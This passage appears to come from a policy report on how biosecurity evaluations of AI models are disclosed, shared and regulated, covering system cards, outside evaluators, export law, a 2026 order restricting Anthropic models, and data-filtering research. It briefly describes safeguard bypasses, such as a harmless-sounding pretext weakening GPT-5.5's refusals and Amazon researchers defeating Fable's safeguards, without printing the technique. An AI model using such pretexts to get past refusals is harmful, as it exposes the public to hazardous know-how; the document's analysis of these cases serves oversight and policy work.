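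The researchers used harmless stand-ins, including a virus that does not cause disease, and kept the tasks biologically separate, so that completing all five would not produce anything dangerous. These precautions allowed them to publish the pass mark for every task, the names of the models, the rules for participants, the statistical plan and the analysis code. The paper's data statement does not list the participants' conversations with the models, which would be the hardest part to check for sensitive content.

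An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks of publishing the trial's results and authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum, which helped to pay for the trial, had announced that a review by an independent board would determine whether and when the results were published. Two of the ten board members named in the paper represented funders, one of which was the Forum, although Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the trial's design.

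The review worked well for a trial that found little effect. A large effect would have been harder to handle, because attackers might have learned from the finding itself that the models were worth using. If boards release reassuring results and hold back alarming ones, the public record will make AI look safer than it is. A board could reduce that problem by promising in advance to announce the direction of every result, even if it withholds the details.

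### What developers disclose in system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and safety tests. Reed and colleagues compared the chemical and biological parts of three such reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the STREAM reporting standard, which all three developers had helped to write. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but none met the other seven. No developer gave an example question, fully described how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated what evidence would have proved its conclusion wrong.

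Google DeepMind gave uncertainty ranges for its VCT results but no human scores for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no uncertainty ranges. None of the missing information would help an attacker, so biosecurity cannot be the reason they left it out.

Anthropic's report also described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, which Reed and colleagues attribute to the consulting firm Deloitte. Readers could not tell from the short description whether the questions asked for isolated facts or for planning. One example with the dangerous parts blacked out would have made this clear, and OpenAI had published a similarly redacted example in earlier work.

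Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about controlled trials of whether a model helps people plan a biological attack. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found one such trial at Anthropic and none at six other developers. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, an outside firm, graded the plans and therefore saw the most sensitive product of the trial, while the public saw a summary.

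By 2026 Anthropic was judging its models against two thresholds. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and "CB-2" if it could replace the scarce experts needed to create new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it had run most of the model's evaluations itself.

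The CB-2 verdict depended on a comparison with an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in this field on additional evidence. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a benchmark of when models should refuse biological questions, describes similar earlier reasoning: Anthropic had judged Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6 and thought Opus 4.8 likely to match or exceed Opus 4.7. Comparing each model with the last saves work, and Anthropic says it may skip expensive human trials for models that are not its most capable. But checking the latest verdict requires tracing the evidence through several documents, and a mistake in an early one could carry through to the rest.

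OpenAI publishes shorter cards. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called the GPT-5.5 card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones, though he was judging the whole document and still found useful information in it. The first point in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra is about cybersecurity, where the model had reached the company's highest risk level. OpenAI (2026) also records changes to the Astra card after its release, so anyone comparing developers has to note which version they read.

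OpenAI let an outside group, SecureBio, publish its own findings on GPT-5.5. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the external filter on biological content switched off. Three of its scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning the models by hand. SecureBio published scores, refusal rates and short quotations in which it replaced the dangerous subject with a general label. Readers can see, for example, that the model sometimes refused a request and then supplied part of the answer, but they can't see what the request was.

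This is probably the best recent example of how much an evaluator can safely disclose, but SecureBio's access had limits. The model itself still refused many of the ABLE tasks, which left too few results to judge its ability. Anthropic describes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards and which it can test internally. Without such a version, even an outside evaluator with the best questions may measure the model's refusals instead of its ability.

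### Government institutes and the Frontier Model Forum

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the British government's AI Security Institute test models before release. The sections on biological results in Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 include red-teaming with CAISI. The Opus 5 card has headings for British tests of cybersecurity and alignment but none for outside biological tests. The headings are an incomplete guide, however, since Bloomfield and colleagues name the British institute, Deloitte and Nemesys Insights among the outside partners developers use for biosecurity evaluations.

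A government institute can bring in staff with security clearances to compare a model's answers with classified knowledge, which no company or university can do alone. It can also tell the developer about a serious problem without making it public. But it is hard to find public rules on which transcripts either institute keeps, for how long, or who else in government may read them. An American agency's copy could also be subject to a records request. A developer therefore has a reason to show CAISI a sensitive transcript on the company's own computers instead of sending a file.

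The Frontier Model Forum mainly circulates material among developers. TakeOverBench quotes Anthropic's statement that the VCT is "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". The Forum has also supported tests through a fund for AI safety research, including one by Nemesys Insights with about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. When the Forum announced this test, the prompts and related papers were still awaiting review for information hazards.

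The Forum handles sensitive material in three ways: it limits who receives a test, checks a dataset before release, and has a board review a trial's results. All three are faster than a government licence. But the Forum's members are the companies whose models the tests assess, and they share an interest in avoiding results that would bring regulation. This doesn't show that they have suppressed any, but it means the Forum's approval cannot replace a check by someone independent of the industry.

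### What secrecy costs

The most direct drawback is that outsiders cannot find mistakes. The o3 report shows that a score can be misleading even when everyone acts in good faith. OpenAI used an easier form of the VCT, in which the model picks a single answer, and both o1 and o3 scored 59 percent. A reader would have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology. When SecureBio ran the harder form that it recommends, o3 scored nine percentage points higher than o1. Reed and colleagues point out that the easier form may have been too easy to separate the two models.

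OpenAI did state which form it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. An outside group found the error because it had both the questions and the models. If only one developer had held the test, nobody else could have found it.

Secrecy also makes it hard to compare developers' results. One developer may use the full VCT and another only the questions without images. Scores also depend on whether the evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers or leaves them out. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 percent of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few questions it answered. Developers could fix much of this by agreeing on one version of each test and one scoring rule, without publishing any questions.

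### The case for keeping tests closed

Good test questions are hard to write and become less useful if their answers get out. The VCT needed 57 virologists, and few people can write a replacement. SecureBio can release a private test later, but it cannot take back answers once someone has posted them. Evaluators who are unsure about a file therefore have good reason to keep it private at first.

An answer key may also be more useful to an attacker than its separate items suggest. For the newer tests, panels of experts chose the laboratory methods that matter most or the pathogens that worry them most. The key to a troubleshooting test also gives checked solutions to practical problems that are hard to search for. The collection could save a capable person a good deal of time even if no single answer is dangerous. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that such help would be less useful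 to beginners, who struggled to carry out the models' instructions, but it provides little evidence about people with laboratory experience.

Prompts and transcripts from red-teaming are even more sensitive, because they can show how to get past a safeguard on a model that millions of people use. SecureBio reported that giving a harmless-sounding reason for a request could sometimes weaken GPT-5.5's refusals. Developers and policymakers need to know about this weakness, but publishing the exact wording would help people exploit it before OpenAI had fixed it.

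To interpret a score, readers need the number of questions, the scoring rule, the human baseline and the score's uncertainty, and none of these arguments justifies withholding them.

### Who is asking for access in 2026

When a developer said it had left something out of a system card for security reasons, Reed and colleagues followed the STREAM standard and counted the item as reported if a third party had vouched for it. They also argued that a wider group of reviewers should see more of the evidence, because the science of these tests is young and developers sometimes run them under severe time pressure.

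In 2026 outside auditors and embedded evaluators, who would work inside a developer's offices or systems, want more information than even a better system card would give them. An auditor needs to see the questions, answers and grading behind a verdict. An embedded evaluator could also watch the tests and ask for another run. Because the evaluator would read the files on the developer's own computers, the developer would not need to send out copies that might leak or end up in a training set. However, few leading virologists can spend months at one company, and sharing some files with a foreign evaluator may require an export licence.

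*BioTIER* reports that there is little guidance on controlled access for verified researchers, and that most policies assume material must be either public or private. Proposals for graded access tiers are meant to fill this gap. For now, each developer decides which outsiders get access, usually under a contract that the public cannot read.

Access also achieves little if an outside evaluator cannot disagree in public. Two items in the STREAM standard cover whether a report describes notable disagreements over what the results mean, and how long people had to interpret the results before release. An evaluator could address both without revealing any biology. A contract that lets the developer veto those answers would protect the company's reputation more than it protects the public.

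## 2025 to 2026: export law applied to AI evaluations and AI models

A developer can choose which outsiders read its test results, but it may need a government licence to share them with a foreign national. Bloomfield and colleagues described this problem for biological tests in December 2025. Six months later, the Commerce Department used export law to bar all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models because of a concern about cyberattacks.

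### How a safety test could break export law

Bloomfield and colleagues describe several ways people could export controlled know-how without leaving the office. A Canadian employee might write prompts meant to make a model explain how to produce a toxin. An American contractor might show a British colleague a test that reveals how to turn a pathogen into a weapon. A European academic at an American university might analyse the final report. If the developer then tries to fix the model, its engineers may have to share the same material again. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss the law in more detail in a separate white paper.

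Each of these exchanges could need its own licence, and some might need approval from both the Commerce and State Departments. Bloomfield and colleagues think this leaves a developer with three poor options. The developer can delay the model while waiting for licences, limit the test to Americans and lose some of the best specialists, or go ahead without licences and risk penalties.

Export law also forbids US persons to knowingly support a biological weapons programme, so American testers might worry that persuading a model to describe steps towards a weapon counts as helping to design one. Bloomfield and colleagues say it should not, because testing a model in good faith is very different from developing a weapon. They still want the Commerce Department to confirm this, so that researchers do not avoid useful work out of fear of prison.

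They also see a benefit in the law. If a public model gives controlled know-how to a foreign user, the developer may be responsible for an illegal export. That risk gives the developer a reason to find out what the model can produce before releasing it.

### One transcript and two evaluators

Suppose a company in California wants two outside evaluators to read the same confidential transcript, in which a model answered questions about dangerous pathogens. One evaluator is British and the other is Brazilian, and both are in the country on temporary work visas. (If either were a permanent resident, sharing the transcript with that person would not be an export.) Whether the company needs a licence depends on what the model wrote:

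| What the transcript contains | British evaluator | Brazilian evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Only published information | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished know-how for making controlled laboratory equipment | No licence | Commerce licence |
| Unpublished know-how for producing a listed pathogen or toxin | Commerce licence | Commerce licence |
| Technical data about an agent on the military list | State Department authorisation | State Department authorisation |

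The rules treat the two evaluators differently only for equipment, because Britain belongs to the Australia Group and Brazil does not. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the Commerce rules let companies share "certain biological technologies" with people from the group's member countries without a licence, and suggest that this may be enough for many developers. That seems too optimistic, because the control list requires a licence for every country when the know-how concerns producing a listed pathogen or toxin, which is what a biological test is most likely to uncover.

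The State Department's rules don't usefully distinguish between the two evaluators either. They exempt some transfers of military technology to Canada, Britain and Australia, but not transfers of information about biological agents.

By Bloomfield and colleagues' estimate, a first licence from either department could take a month or more. The company could apply to both at once, but it would first have to work out which passages fall under which rules. If the test lasted about a week, as SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 did, it would be over well before either evaluator could read the transcript.

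A British evaluator who worked for the government might not need a licence from the Commerce Department. One exception to its rules allows transfers to a foreign agency that is working with the United States or an ally on biodefence or on stopping the spread of weapons. The agency must use the information for official purposes, so the exception would not cover a private consultant. The company could also remove the controlled passages and show both evaluators the rest, but they would then have to assess the model without seeing its most dangerous answers.

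### How much this matters in practice

Much evaluation data probably falls outside the controls. Scores, grading rules and proxy questions rarely contain instructions for producing anything. The public WMDP benchmark was released after its developers had lawyers assess it under both sets of rules. Models also learn largely from public text, so many of their answers only repeat published information.

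The exclusions for public information are harder to apply when an answer combines scattered facts into guidance nobody has published. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that giving that guidance privately to one user does not make it public. The State Department also defines public information more narrowly than the Commerce Department does, based on specific channels such as bookshops and libraries. A company that wants to rely on these exclusions has to compare the transcript with the published literature, which can take an expert hours.

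Bloomfield and colleagues do not estimate how often a test produces controlled know-how. Their examples are hypothetical, and they name no developer that has paid a penalty or postponed a model because of the problem. Foreign experts do take part in testing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June 2026. Anthropic does not say whether the institute needed a licence or saw any controlled material. The absence of known penalties does not show that the law is harmless, because a company that quietly kept foreigners out of its most sensitive tests would leave no public record of it.

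Developers can reduce the delay by planning ahead. A multi-year licence, which either department can issue, would suit a developer that uses the same evaluators for every model, but would help less when a new specialist joined at short notice. The application must also specify the information, but a test is run to find out what the model will produce. The developer would therefore have to describe whole subjects in advance, which officials might be reluctant to approve.

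Universities and defence contractors also use technology control plans, which combine staff screening, secure computers, logs, training and audits. The Just Security article recommends them for AI companies, because foreign employees may work with internal versions of a model that lack the public version's safeguards. A good plan keeps controlled answers from people who have no licence to see them and gives regulators evidence that the company took care, but it cannot authorise the Brazilian evaluator to read the transcript.

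### OpenAI's request and the proposed safe harbour

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI asked the White House science office for a broader solution, in a submission mostly about electricity and manufacturing (Lehane, 2025). The company proposed that the Commerce and State Departments issue "general authorizations" for exports connected with AI safety work on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other sensitive subjects, or confirm that companies do not need authorization. OpenAI wanted to test its models with "vetted personnel" without going through a long licensing process.

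The request shows that at least one large developer considered the problem serious enough to raise with the White House. It is weaker evidence of actual delays, because Lehane gave no example of a delayed test. He also did not say how companies would vet people or who would check the vetting. In the same submission, he asked the government to exempt from the Freedom of Information Act sensitive technical data that companies voluntarily give to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That exemption would remove one reason for developers to keep their transcripts on their own computers.

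Five weeks after OpenAI's request, Bloomfield and colleagues were still asking both departments for guidance. They wanted faster reviews with guaranteed response times, and clear instructions on which licences suit AI tests. They also proposed a safe harbour, meaning a narrow exception that would let approved organisations share test material with foreign specialists without a licence for each case. The conditions might include:

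- The foreign specialists come from specified low-risk countries.
- The organisation screens its staff and follows biosecurity procedures.
- It keeps records of its evaluations for the government to review.
- Auditors check periodically that it has met the conditions.

This proposal is better than OpenAI's because it specifies what a company must do in return for the exception. It revives the 2007 proposal to treat "trusted entities" more quickly. The government could also withdraw approval from a company that broke the conditions, without ending the exception for other companies.

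The safe harbour has weaknesses too. A list of low-risk countries would probably admit the British evaluator, but it might not help the Brazilian one, however well qualified they were. Companies would have to keep records that included their most dangerous transcripts, so the rule would need security standards and a date for destroying them. The exception would also have to cover both departments' rules. If only the Commerce Department adopted it, a company would still have to search each transcript for military data before sharing it.

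### Controlled answers from public models

A model might also disclose controlled know-how outside testing. The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, tested publicly available models from four leading American developers. Its staff worked with an expert who had helped the State Department decide which items its rules cover. They asked straightforward questions about several categories on the military list, without trying to defeat safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

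The test had important limits, most of which the Just Security article acknowledges. The institute set out to show that models could produce such information, not to measure how often they do. Nobody checked the answers by building the items. Accuracy matters legally as well as practically, because a wrong answer is arguably not information "required" to produce anything. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid helping people get around the rules. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the test or tell whether it included biology, so it should not be cited as a finding about pathogens.

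If the institute is right, a developer may be exporting controlled information whenever a foreign user receives such an answer. The Just Security article argues that the developer, not the user, is the exporter, at least when the developer runs the model itself. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, so a developer could be liable even if the user had tricked the model.

Developers cannot easily comply with that rule. Deciding whether an answer is controlled takes expert analysis, and the result depends partly on the user's nationality, which the model cannot reliably determine. Blocking every subject on the control lists would make the models useless for much ordinary engineering and science. The article recommends concentrating on the most dangerous subjects and considering whether foreign models already give the same answers.

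### The order of June 12, 2026

The government's first attempt to control access to a model was much broader than that. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts how export law had reached AI in stages, beginning in October 2022 with tighter controls on advanced chips bound for China. In January 2025, the Biden administration added model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

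Anthropic's Mythos 5 was a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and Fable 5 was essentially the same model with added safeguards for public use. Within days of Fable's release, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could have access to either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026).

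Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department can privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

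The dispute began when Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards in a test. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

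The public could not judge between these accounts without seeing what the researchers had asked and what Fable had answered. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the government had described its evidence only verbally. The government had good reason not to publish a working technique, but it could have given Anthropic a written description of the evidence. Without one, the company could not be sure what to fix.

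### Exemption and withdrawal

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that partly restored access to Mythos 5. It allowed Anthropic to provide the model without a licence to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The listed organisations were American ones that operate or defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, although the dispute had started over that model's safeguards.

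Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing it. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for releasing models. The company said it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were strong. CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

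Lutnick also kept the option of restoring the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The terms applied only to Anthropic, so other developers had no rule to follow.

### Whether using a model is an export

Most of the legal criticism concerned the idea that a person who types a question into a model has received an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the order had a plausible legal framework and distinguished three things it might control. Model weights are the easiest to treat as technology, but ordinary users never receive them because they stay on the developer's servers. A control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers the company might need to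 fix the safeguards. Individual answers might count as technology if they contained information needed for a controlled item. General access to the model is the hardest to fit under the rules.

The Commerce Department's past positions counted against the order. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau treated remote use of software as outside its rules if the user did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 the bureau said potential access to technology was not a "release", the legal term for disclosure. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters doubted the bureau already had it.

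The department could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting a huge number of its answers and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review compares this with extracting source code from a finished program, which is also possible but difficult. The rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, so access to a model arguably should not count as one either.

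The two provisions that Lutnick cited also raised problems. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is a poor reason for cutting off a programmer in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for the intelligence concern, but finds no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

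These objections protect a company much less if it shares a biological transcript, because an evaluator who reads a model's answer has received specific information, not just access to a model that might provide it. If the answer contains unpublished know-how for producing a listed pathogen, the ordinary rules on deemed exports apply without any new theory about AI. Bloomfield and colleagues' concern would therefore remain even if a court had struck down the June order.

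### The lawsuit and the government's defence

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion's developers in Canada had lost access to Fable, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic did not join the case. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls.

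Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, defended the order before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, but said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He said that CAISI, not his bureau, assesses such risks for the department. The State, Defense and Energy Departments had not reviewed the letter, he said, and did not have to, because an is-informed letter follows a different procedure from a licence application.

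That is why the department could act within days of a report. It also means one department could withdraw a product from users worldwide without the checks that apply to a single biological export licence. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement.

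Kessler expected further rules on the release of advanced models, according to S&P Global (2026). In the meantime, he said, companies knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process. That threat makes the process only partly voluntary, but it may also be the main reason a developer with no federal contracts would let the government test its models.

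### Screening by nationality

The June case shows how badly a nationality rule can fit a service used by the public. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. To keep such a service running under the order, a developer would have had to determine each user's citizenship or residence status and keep foreigners out of shared accounts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their business customers to consider whether they need such controls.

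The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment that officials can track. The argument holds for software people can download, but Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint. The company turned off both models within hours, though it could not turn them off for foreigners alone.

A confidential evaluation involves far fewer people, and the developer usually knows them all. The developer can check the passports and visas of a dozen virologists in an afternoon, so the shutdown is poor evidence that screening evaluators is impractical. The harder problems are the wait for a licence and the exclusion of people whose expertise the test requires.

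The case is better evidence about that exclusion. As worded, the June 12 order covered foreign evaluators as well as customers, so even Britain's AI Security Institute would have needed a licence to keep testing the models. It also covered the foreign employees who might have helped repair Fable's safeguards, and the June 26 exemption let them use only Mythos. Anthropic still produced a new filter, and nobody has shown how much the restriction slowed that work.

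Nationality was more relevant to the concern about foreign intelligence services than it would be to biological misuse, where a lone American is also a threat. Even so, by June 26 the department no longer relied on nationality alone. Anthropic could give Mythos to a Canadian who worked for an approved American organisation, but not to one who worked for Legion. This was a more sensible way to sort users, and closer to what Bloomfield and colleagues want for evaluators. But the department did not publish its criteria for approving organisations, and the exemption let approved organisations decide which of their foreign employees used the model. Someone would also need to check the individual readers of a hazardous answer key.

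## 2026: proposals for tiered access, and a trial application to evaluation data

Between October 2025 and February 2026, three groups of researchers published proposals for deciding who may see or use dangerous biological information, all more systematic than the Commerce Department's letters. The proposals deal with the data used to train biological AI models, the models themselves, and the findings of biosecurity research. None is about AI evaluation data, but an evaluator could borrow something from each.

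### Five levels for pathogen data

In 2025 more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help someone use AI to develop biological weapons. They had met to mark 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed how to do early genetic engineering safely. *Science* published a proposal for such controls on February 5, 2026. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, describe the system in more detail. (Doni Bloomfield also co-wrote the paper on export controls and AI tests.)

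The system has five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs. A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could learn from it:

| Level | Data | Access | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
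| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Verified identity | Hardware keys and watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Data on what makes viruses that infect people transmissible, harmful or hard to treat | Approval of the intended use | A secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than known natural forms | Screening in advance | A secure environment with facial recognition and full records of the data's history |

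The names resemble the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the numbers do not correspond.

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", where approved users can run their programs on the data but cannot take the data away. Staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through a service called OpenSAFELY. A model trained on the most hazardous pathogen data would also have to stay inside the environment.

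Some of the other safeguards are further from practical use. Bloomfield and colleagues say that watermarks in biological data are hard to preserve when the data is edited, and that it may be impossible to hide data throughout a research project from the people who run the computers.

The levels would apply only to newly created data. Judd (2026) points out in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that anyone can already download the genetic sequences of many select agents from public databases. Nobody could recall all the copies. The proposal therefore concentrates on new data, especially "functional" data, which show what a virus does as well as what its genes are.

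Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the levels into specific rules. The lead scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, and a committee at the institution or in the region would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would handle the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues want these protections partly because committees at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to grant access to human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some of the committees' decisions seem arbitrary.

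The rules would apply to private companies as well as grant holders, although restricting the sharing of privately funded findings could conflict with the First Amendment. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH write a first version of the rules if Congress does not act quickly.

They criticise earlier policies for asking scientists what results they "reasonably anticipated", yet define their own levels with the same phrase. The Board would have to replace that phrase with named viral families, types of data and quantities, which is probably the hardest part of the work.

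### Four levels for biological AI tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI tools trained on biological data, such as programs that predict protein structures. Carter and Butchello wrote the report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, after interviewing tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts.

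A tool's risk level depends mainly on how much its abilities would help someone cause harm. A tool is more worrying if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact might be at level 1. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory results would be at level 4.

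The checks on users also depend on how the developer provides the tool. Someone who downloads the whole model can remove its safeguards and pass it on. Someone who uses it through an online interface never holds a copy, so the developer can watch for unusual requests and cut off access. Carter and Butchello therefore ask less of online users:

| Risk level | To download the whole model | To use it online |
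|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same users, if they have a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4, high | The same users, if they have a specific project that requires the tool | The same users, if they have a reason to use the tool |

For the lightest check, the developer confirms the user's email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. If users also need a reason for access, the developer might hold a video call or inspect government identification, and look for publications or other evidence that the person works in science. If access is for a specific project, the developer would check funding documents or contact a colleague who knows about the work. Carter and Butchello based these practices on how companies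 that make DNA to order screen their customers.

These checks are quicker than the FBI's check for select agents but weaker, because they don't search for criminal records or links to terrorism. *Know your scientist* proposes a system modelled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. Institutions would vouch for their researchers, software would screen what the tool produces, and the provider would watch for worrying patterns in each person's use over time. The monitoring is important because vouching does little against a trusted insider, such as the scientist the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

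### RAND's test for research findings

The RAND working paper *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) contains rules for RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. The paper, which had not been peer reviewed, covers findings that could help someone cause harm.

Before a project starts, the lead researcher fills in a form about the hazardous information the project might produce and the benefits of that information. This usually takes less than 30 minutes. If the project goes ahead, the researcher completes a longer form within eight weeks and no later than the project's midpoint, which takes about an hour. The researcher repeats both forms at the end, before publication.

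The longer form includes scores from 1 to 5 for the likelihood of misuse and for its consequences. The averages give the project a place on a five-by-five grid, which points to one of four outcomes:

- Publish everything.
- Publish the results without hazardous parts, such as the methods or sensitive datasets.
- Share the results only with selected people who need to know them.
- Do not do the research.

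The grid is crude for rare disasters because it can give a 0.01 percent chance and a 1 percent chance the same score. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend estimating expected harm separately for unlikely but severe events. The centre's leaders can consult independent reviewers, but they keep the final decision.

Atanda and colleagues cite al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, whose organisers took methods from scientific journals, to show that open publication can be dangerous. The programme is good evidence that terrorists read the literature, but it never led to the large attack they planned, which suggests that reading was not enough to carry one out.

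### Whether withholding data limits a model

Controls on training data are worthwhile only if models are less capable without the data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI tools will keep depending on patterns in large datasets. There is early evidence from two such tools that particular data matter. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, and Evo 2, which models genomes, left out data on certain viruses, and both tools did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Evo 2 improved when researchers trained it further on some of the missing data. Leaving data out of a model therefore achieves less if anyone can obtain the data and train the model on them.

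O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several versions of one model from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). They trained one version on all the data, and the others on data from which software had removed documents that seemed related to biological threats.

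The strictest filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a milder filter sent the flagged documents to a second program for closer inspection and removed 4.96 percent. The second program used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

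The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered model on biology questions from the public WMDP benchmark, and about the same on unrelated subjects. They scored no better than chance on a version of the test that did not show the possible answers together.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, and were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with existing methods that suppress knowledge after training.

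These results probably show filtering at its best. O'Brien and colleagues drew their blocklist from the same collection of papers they later used to attack the models, so the filter was unusually well matched to the attack. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which a determined group could easily exceed. The models were also small and not meant to compete with the best of their size, let alone the leading models of 2026.

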